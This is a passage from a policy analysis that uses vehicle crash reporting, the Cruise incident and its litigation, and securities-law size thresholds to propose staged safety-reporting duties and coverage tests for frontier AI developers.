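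Quarterly counts are too slow for software that a company can change overnight, so in June 2021 NHTSA ordered specific companies to report individual crashes. It issued this Standing General Order under its existing power to demand information, which required no new statute or formal regulation.

The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a person pays attention throughout. A company must report a sufficiently serious crash if either kind of system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed several of the reporting duties, effective 16 June 2025. The earlier deadlines in the table come from Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

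| | Before | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within one day | Within five days |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | Within five days | Within five days |
| Crash in which a vehicle needs towing, with no other trigger | Within five days | Within five days for automated driving; not reportable for Level 2 |
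| Other automated-driving crashes | Monthly | Monthly, generally if damage exceeds $1,000 |
| Month with no crashes | Report required | No report |

The changes save work but make trends harder to see. A company's crash total could fall after June 2025 simply because a $600 scrape with another car no longer counted.

Under the order, the reporting deadline runs from when a company has notice of a crash. It has notice as soon as it receives information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. A company therefore can't delay its report by investigating slowly. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

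NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative, which is often the most informative part.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns against ranking companies by these reports, because they don't include fleet size or distance driven. A company with 40 crashes in 10 million miles has a much lower crash rate than one with 10 crashes in 1 million miles. Companies whose cars transmit detailed data also learn of more crashes, so they may report more than companies that rely on customers to tell them.

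### Takeover counts and crash rates

California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the car's autonomous mode switched off or the test driver took over. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published the results each year, and reporters used them to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu ranked first, with one takeover per 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, with one per 13,219. But Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles and reported six takeovers. Three more takeovers would have put it behind Waymo, which had driven about 1.45 million miles.

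Even large samples would not have made the ranking reliable. Companies have fewer takeovers when they test on quiet suburban roads than when they test downtown at rush hour. They have more when they tell drivers to intervene at the first doubt rather than wait, although that testing is probably safer. Companies could therefore improve their ranking by avoiding difficult roads and discouraging caution. The measure also left out cars without a driver, which matter most once a service opens to the public.

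Cruise reported about one takeover per 96,000 miles in 2022, among the best results in the state. After the crash described below, its chief executive said remote staff had been assisting its driverless cars 2% to 4% of the time. The two figures cover different operations, and both could be accurate, but anyone who relied on the first would have badly underestimated how much human help the cars needed.

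California has now dropped disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV wrote that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary interventions. Under regulations that Digital Policy Alert dates to 28 April 2026, companies instead report failures that stop the system from driving reliably. They must also report stranded vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement*.

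Injury crashes per mile are a much better measure, because an injury is a harm in itself and human drivers provide a benchmark. Kusano and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked for Waymo, divided the crashes the company had reported to NHTSA by the roughly 7.1 million miles its driverless cars had covered. They found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas, which means Waymo's cars had about four injury crashes over a distance in which people would have had about 20. Waymo has since repeated the comparison over more than 100 million miles and found a similar gap.

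The comparison still depends on choices Waymo made. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to estimate the human crash rate and match it to the kinds of roads the cars use. Death rates also take far longer to measure than injury rates. Kalra and Paddock (2016), at the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers on that measure.

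Some figures that AI developers publish, such as how often an automated monitor blocks an agent's actions, resemble takeover counts. Harm per million tasks would be a better measure, but nobody has a reliable count of the harm human staff cause in the same work to compare it with.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a GM subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

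Cruise's leaders, including chief executive Kyle Vogt, learned about the dragging within hours, but the company gave reporters a video that ended before the dragging and told them the car had stopped after the impact. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees tried to show regulators the full video the next day. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and the employees did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

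The dragging became public on 24 October, when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits and Cruise acknowledged what had happened. The company paused its driverless service nationwide two days later, and on 8 November it recalled all 950 of its cars. Vogt resigned that month.

| Authority | Action | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspended permits for driverless testing and public service, citing safety and misrepresentation | October 2023 |
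| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty for withholding information | June 2024 |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, plus extra reporting | September 2024 |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | November 2024 |

In the criminal case, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if Cruise met the conditions of their agreement. Under its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise also had to report how many cars it operated and how far they drove, which the general order does not require.

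The three fines came to about $2.1 million, a trivial amount for a company on which GM had spent billions. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it stopped the company from running driverless cars in its main market. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. California's frontier AI law lets the state seek a fine from a developer that misreports an incident, but does not let it withdraw the developer's model.

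### The investors' claims

Investors in GM sued GM, Cruise and several executives under Rule 10b-5, which also covers statements made outside SEC filings. On 28 March 2025 Judge Shalina Kumar, a federal judge in Michigan, dismissed some claims and let others go forward. She assumed that the investors' allegations were true, as courts must at that stage (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, FindLaw).

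| Statement | March 2025 ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Dismissed | The companies had explained that this meant no driver in the car |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Proceeds against Cruise, Vogt and its operations chief | The term has a technical definition that the cars allegedly did not meet |
| The cars were "safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | The complaint gave no figures for human drivers |
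| Press statements that left out the dragging | Proceeds against Cruise and Vogt | Vogt allegedly approved them after learning the truth |
| The technology was ready for commercial use | Proceeds against all defendants | The defendants challenged this claim too late |

Under the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, a Level 4 system must do all the driving in the conditions it was designed for. If something goes wrong, it must also bring the car to a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The investors alleged that remote staff sometimes directed the cars and that cars often stalled in traffic. Kumar held that either allegation could make the Level 4 claim false. The 2% to 4% figure was therefore evidence against Cruise, even though the company had never reported it as a safety metric.

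The investors' challenge to the safety comparison failed for almost the opposite reason. They alleged that Cruise's cars drove erratically and had trouble recognising children, but Kumar could not tell whether people drove any better. A company that says only that it is "safer than a human" may therefore be harder to sue than one that publishes 0.6 crashes against 2.8, because investors can check those figures.

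It also mattered which executives had seen the internal figures. Vogt and the operations chief allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened, which helped to show that they knew of the problem or recklessly ignored it. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board, but the investors did not specifically allege that she had seen data contradicting the Level 4 claim, so Kumar dismissed that part of the case against her. The ruling could discourage executives from reading safety reports, so a rule that requires a safety figure might also require a named executive to review it.

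The case also shows how plaintiffs can inflate a correct figure. Cruise had estimated that a similar collision might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The investors converted this to between 82 and 820 collisions a day, which Kumar repeated. That rate would require Cruise's software to drive about 8.2 billion miles a day, close to the total for all American drivers. If the 950 cars had each driven 100 miles a day, the estimate would have meant one collision every three and a half months to three years.

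GM's shares fell by about 2.3%, 4.8% and 3% after the three disclosures that the investors cited. GM was worth roughly $40 billion at the time, so even the smallest fall erased about $900 million of market value, more than 400 times the fines.

### From a safety regulator to a shareholder suit

Pao and colleagues write that the court used the regulatory record as a benchmark for Cruise's public statements. Kumar's opinion supports a slightly narrower reading. She compared the press statements with what had happened in the crash, and relied heavily on Quinn Emanuel's findings about what Vogt knew. Cruise's dealings with regulators were further evidence, because it had told some regulators the truth and kept it from others, which made an innocent explanation for the press statements less convincing. The DMV's suspension then revealed the truth, and the share price fell.

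Cruise was not publicly traded, and its press statements did not mention GM's shares. Kumar held that this did not matter, because analysts valuing GM would have taken the statements into account. The AI developer in the earlier example, which told a regulator 2% and the press 0.2%, could face the same kind of claim even if it filed neither figure with the SEC.

Investors would find it hard to obtain the regulator's copy at first, because the 1995 securities reform law generally prevents them from demanding a company's documents until a judge has decided whether the case can proceed. Investors in the Cruise case had a published investigation, former employees and public action by the DMV. California keeps AI developers' summaries of internal-use risk confidential, so investors might need a leak or an enforcement case before they could use one.

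Publication would remove that obstacle. If NHTSA published a false crash narrative, investors could argue that the narrative itself misled the market. Kumar did not have to decide that question because the claims before her concerned what Cruise and GM had told the press and investors.

Investors also have to sue whoever made the statement. In February 2026 Kumar reconsidered part of her ruling and dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) by GM's lawyers, Paul, Weiss. She left the claims against Cruise and its former executives in place. Those executives had made the disputed statements about commercial readiness, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). Shareholders in Alphabet could face the same difficulty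 if they sued over a safety claim by an executive of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

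## Phasing in duties by company size

Most of the older reporting regimes excuse small companies or give them more time. Small carmakers tell NHTSA only about claims involving deaths, and the SEC's market-risk and climate rules both started with the largest companies. Researchers have learned most about this kind of phasing from audits of internal financial controls, which are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve each payment.

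Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers to assess their company's controls every year and its outside auditor to check those controls and give its own opinion. The managers' assessment resembles an AI developer reporting its own safety tests, and the audit resembles an outside evaluator checking those tests.

### How a delay became an exemption

The SEC wrote its rules on internal controls in 2003 and at first gave companies with a public float below $75 million about ten months longer to comply than bigger ones, which started with their accounts for late 2004. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) recounts how the agency kept postponing the smaller companies' start date, most recently in October 2009. Their managers began assessing controls in late 2007, but their auditors never had to. In July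 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the audit, in the same act that put mine-safety counts into company reports.

That exemption covered about 60% of reporting companies. In 2012 Congress extended it to most newly listed companies with less than $1 billion in revenue, for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC extended it to most companies with less than $100 million in revenue.

Congress permanently exempted companies with floats below $75 million from the audit just as it was getting cheaper. SEC staff reported in 2011, after the exemption, that costs had risen steeply at first and then fallen once regulators simplified the audit standard in 2007, so part of the cost had been temporary. The staff recommended keeping the audit for companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million.

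### What the $75 million line did

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared companies just above the $75 million line, which had to comply in 2004, with companies just below it, which did not. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so later differences between them probably came from the rule. Complying roughly doubled a company's audit fees, adding about $700,000. Companies that complied also reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had hoped, but their market value fell relative to the others. Iliev concluded that the rule cost small companies more than it benefited them. His result covers the expensive early period and companies near the line, so it doesn't show that the audit's costs exceeded its benefits for large companies.

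Later cost estimates are lower. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed 98 companies that lost their exemption and reported in 2025 that their audit fees rose by a median of about $219,000.

Some companies avoided the rule by staying small. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared companies under the size threshold with control groups. The companies under the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also published more bad news and reported lower earnings. Managers normally want a higher share price, so the extra bad news suggests that some of them were deliberately holding the price down.

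Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, looked for the same behaviour in data from 1992 to 2018. If companies ignored a threshold, the number of companies would change smoothly across it. They found more companies than expected just below three float thresholds, mostly because those companies had borrowed money instead of issuing shares. For example, a company with 10 million outside shares at $7.80 has a float of $78 million. If it borrows $3.9 million and buys back 500,000 shares, its float falls to $74.1 million and it keeps its exemption.

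The researchers estimated from the amount of clustering that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value. They also found that these costs explain only a small part of the long decline in the number of listed companies.

The clustering may not last. Dharmapala (2022) found it just below $75 million from 2003 to 2009 but almost none from 2010 to 2015. Cheaper audits may be part of the reason, since they reduce what a company saves by staying below the threshold.

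The harm to investors when small companies skipped the audit is harder to measure. From 2021 to 2024, managers reported ineffective controls at about 5% of large accelerated filers, 16% of mid-sized filers and 42% of the smallest filers, most of which have no audit of controls. Small companies have fewer accountants and probably had weaker controls to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure the audit's effect. A 2024 working paper by McCallen and colleagues found no significant decline in the quality of controls or accounts among companies exempted from the audit in 2020. But the SEC staff's 2011 review found that auditors' testing had generally revealed weaknesses that managers had not disclosed.

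In the SEC's data, about a quarter of companies in the smallest class reported ineffective controls four years in a row, so admitting a weakness every year did not make them fix it. Fewer than 6% of exempt companies paid for the audit voluntarily in 2024. If AI developers behaved similarly, few would pay for an outside check of their safety figures until a law required it.

### The SEC's 2026 proposal

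On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting most listed companies from its most extensive requirements. A company now generally becomes a large accelerated filer when its float reaches $700 million and it has been reporting for a year. Under the proposal, it would need a float of at least $2 billion in two consecutive years and 60 months of reporting. Every other company would get the lighter treatment that small companies get now. Large accelerated filers would fall from 35.4% of reporting companies to 19.2%, according to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026).

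The SEC defends the $2 billion threshold on the grounds that companies above it would make up less than a fifth of the total but account for 93.5% of all public float, so most investors' money would still be in companies with full duties. The agency expects the whole package to save companies about $1.9 billion a year. It also published two alternatives, which would raise the $700 million threshold in step with either inflation since 2006, to about $1.15 billion, or the S&P 500 share index, to $3.85 billion.

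This defence doesn't work for the 60-month rule, because that rule exempts companies that are already above the size threshold. The SEC estimates that 1,234 companies would be in the top class if it kept the one-year wait, compared with 1,146 under the five-year wait. The longer wait therefore exempts only 88 more companies, all young and highly valued.

Anthropic, which listed in November 2026 and was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price, would be in that position. Under the current rules it would enter the top class at the end of 2027, and its auditor would give an opinion on its controls in the annual report due about two months later. Under the proposal it could not enter the top class until the end of 2031, so its first full annual report would come in early 2032. SpaceX would follow the same timetable.

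Until then, Anthropic would not need an audit of its controls or a shareholder vote on executives' pay, and it would have 90 days to file its annual report instead of the 60 that a large accelerated filer has. It could also leave risk factors out of its 10-K and 10-Q, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb in *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Almost everything Anthropic told investors about dangerous models was in the risk factors of its prospectus. Most small companies include the section even though they don't have to, and Anthropic might well do the same.

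The SEC seems aware of the problem. It asked commenters whether "the very largest new registrants" need five years and whether their audits of controls should start sooner. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the agency not to adopt the proposal in its current form. He wrote that Congress designed the five-year concession as a temporary on-ramp for small newcomers, whereas the proposal would make light reporting the permanent default for about 81% of companies. He also questioned the SEC's authority to do this.

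The SEC does not appear to have adopted the rule by early December 2026. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* (2026) reports that commenters disagreed about the $2 billion threshold, the audit exemption and the five-year wait. A companion proposal from the same day, also pending, would let a newly listed company use the short Form S-3 without waiting a year, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026). Under the two proposals together, investors would buy new shares sooner, relying on annual reports that contain less.

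### Europe's retreat on sustainability reports

The European Union has also cut back a phased duty. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, would eventually have made about 50,000 companies report on their environmental and social effects. Large listed companies with more than 500 employees published their first reports in 2025. Other large companies were to follow in 2026, and smaller listed ones in 2027.

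In April 2025 the EU delayed the duty for both later groups by two years. In December 2025 the European Parliament and national governments agreed to narrow the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. This exempts the great majority of the companies originally due to report, including some that had already published a report.

The EU also dropped its plan to move from limited to reasonable assurance. American lawmakers and regulators have repeatedly cut assurance requirements too. Under Section 404, Congress exempted small companies from the auditor's check but kept the managers' own assessment, and California waived assurance in the first year of its emissions reports. Companies can easily point to what outside checks cost, but the errors those checks prevent are hard to see. If an AI law phases in assurance last, there is therefore a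 real risk that assurance will never start.

### The thresholds in AI proposals

None of the main AI schemes uses public float, so they treat listed and private companies alike. The three American schemes combine the computing power a developer used for training with a financial measure, while the EU AI Act has no financial test.

| Scheme | Computing power for training | Money | How the line can move |
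|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Fullest duties above $500 million in revenue last year, counting affiliates | The state reviews its definitions yearly, but only the legislature can change them |
| ARI's blueprint | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | At least $100 million spent on training in the past year | The regulator reviews it on a fixed cycle and later adopts a capability test |
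| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | An agency reviews it at least yearly; a capability test may follow |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities |

The two American proposals would cover different companies. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets its computing threshold at a tenth of ARI's but its financial threshold much higher. ARI's blueprint would cover a company that spent $150 million to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and had little revenue, but Anthropic's would not. The reverse is true of a company with a $2 billion research budget whose largest model used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

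Anthropic's earlier post, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, gave about $100 million in yearly revenue as an example of a possible cutoff. Anthropic's newer figure is five times as high and matches California's.

Revenue is the slowest of these measures to react. A developer can spend billions and train a dangerous model a year or two before it sells much, and California adds to the delay by using revenue from the previous calendar year. Training spending reacts faster, but it will miss more developers as the cost of training equally capable models falls.

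### Should a small developer be spared?

The strongest reason to spare small companies is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. An outside check costing $219,000 would take more than 2% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 million, but about 0.004% at one that earns $5 billion. Anthropic's earlier post argues that thresholds should protect start-ups whose models are unlikely to harm national security or cause a catastrophe. A regulator with a few dozen examiners would also learn more by examining five large developers than 200 small ones.

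In securities law, the damage from exempting small companies is limited because investors cannot lose more than the companies are worth. Exempting companies that account for 6.5% of public float puts roughly that share of investors' money under lighter rules. The damage from an AI model is not limited by the size of its developer. A 40-person company could publish a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and the harm would depend on the model's abilities and on who used it. If the company released the model's weights, nobody could take them back.

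The case for exempting small companies is stronger for some duties than for others. A regulator would learn very little from the share of computing a small company devotes to autonomous research, so it would be reasonable to ask for that figure only from developers that spend heavily. Results on a test for bioweapon skills matter just as much from a small company as from a large one. A law could therefore base requirements for process figures and audits on a developer's spending, and requirements for dangerous-capability tests and incident reports on what the model can do.

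### Three invented developers

Suppose a law takes effect on 1 January 2028. The table shows when three imaginary developers would have to start filing full safety reports under each of three tests lawmakers could choose.

The float test copies the SEC's proposal, and the revenue test copies California's. The capability test covers any developer whose model reaches a set score on a government-run test of dangerous capabilities.

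Alder is a trillion-dollar company that listed in November 2026 and has revenue far above $500 million. Birch is private and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. It has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP that already reaches the set score, but its revenue doesn't pass $500 million until 2029. It lists in June 2030 with a float of $20 billion. Cedar has 40 staff and $8 million in revenue. It trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that reaches the set score, and releases the weights in March 2029.

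| | Float test | Revenue test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | End of 2031 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |
| Birch | End of 2035 | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2028 |
| Cedar | Never | Never | Before its release in March 2029 |

The float test does worst, because it exempts the biggest company for four years and gives Birch a reason to stay private. The revenue test handles Alder well but misses Birch for two years. Either ARI's or Anthropic's spending test would have covered Birch from the start. Neither proposal would cover Cedar, which uses too little computing power to meet ARI's threshold and has too little money to meet Anthropic's. The EU would presume that Cedar's model poses systemic risk if Cedar offered it in Europe.

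Only the capability test covers all three, but nobody knows that Cedar's model is dangerous until somebody tests it. If the law left the testing to Cedar, Cedar could stay outside the law by not testing. To avoid this, a regulator could require any company about to release a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to give the government a copy a few weeks earlier, and the government would run the test at its own expense. Most small companies would have no further duties. A company with a more efficient training method could still stay below the threshold, so the regulator would also need the power to call in a model for testing because of its results elsewhere.

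### A staged design

The same law could bring in duties in stages. These dates are illustrative, but the statute itself should contain the real ones.

| From | What covered developers do | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | File quarterly results on a common test, incident counts with the amount of activity monitored, computing shares and review rates | The regulator |
| 1 January 2029 | Publish the test results and incident counts; computing shares follow a year late | Everyone |
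| 1 January 2030 | Have an independent examiner give limited assurance on the counts and rates | Everyone sees the opinion |
| 1 January 2032 | Move to reasonable assurance, including tests of the developer's own monitors | Everyone sees the opinion |

The private year would give the regulator time to settle the definitions before anyone ranks the companies. Developers will almost certainly count incidents differently at first, as carmakers did when they chose among NHTSA's codes. But the private stage could become permanent, as the SEC's temporary choice of market-risk methods did. The law should therefore start publication automatically and let the regulator delay it once, by no more than six months, and only if it publishes its reason.

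Two years is a long wait for an outside check, given that METR and others already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic proposes that developers engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator's view of the developer's risk assessment would be useful from the start, and the law could require it alongside the first filings. Assurance on a figure is a narrower job, and an examiner can't do it until the definitions are settled and there is about a year of records.

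The assurance stage also needs a fallback in case too few private firms can do the work, since a shortage would be the obvious excuse for delay. ARI's blueprint has a good one. Government examiners do all the checking at first. When an official certifies that enough accredited private firms exist for a given area of risk, each developer also hires one. Later, each developer would choose one private firm and the government would assign another. If the private market never develops, the government keeps doing the checks and the duty continues.

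A later legislature can cut back any statute, as happened with the European directive. But when the date is written into law, each delay or cutback requires a vote, whereas the SEC could postpone the Section 404 audit for small companies on its own, year after year.

Companies will also try to stay below the law's thresholds. ARI's blueprint covers a developer only if it meets both the computing test and the spending test, so a company could avoid the law by keeping its yearly training spending at $99 million. A law that covers a developer if it meets any one of several tests is much harder to avoid. The law should add up computing and spending across affiliates, and include models that a company uses only internally, as ARI proposes.

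The SEC would require a company to stay above $2 billion for two years before moving up, so that a brief jump in its share price doesn't change its duties. An AI model's capabilities don't fall back the way a share price can, so a developer should owe reports as soon as it meets any threshold, and should stay covered until it has been below all of them for two full years.

The duties should also rise in steps. Companies clustered at $75 million partly because one more dollar of float could cost them several hundred thousand dollars. If developers approaching the line already had to send the regulator a short annual statement of their training runs and spending, crossing it would cost them less, and the regulator would know who was close. Researchers could detect the clustering because they had data on thousands of companies. With perhaps ten developers near an AI threshold, no statistical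 test would show it, so an examiner would have to read the training plans and ask why a run stopped at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
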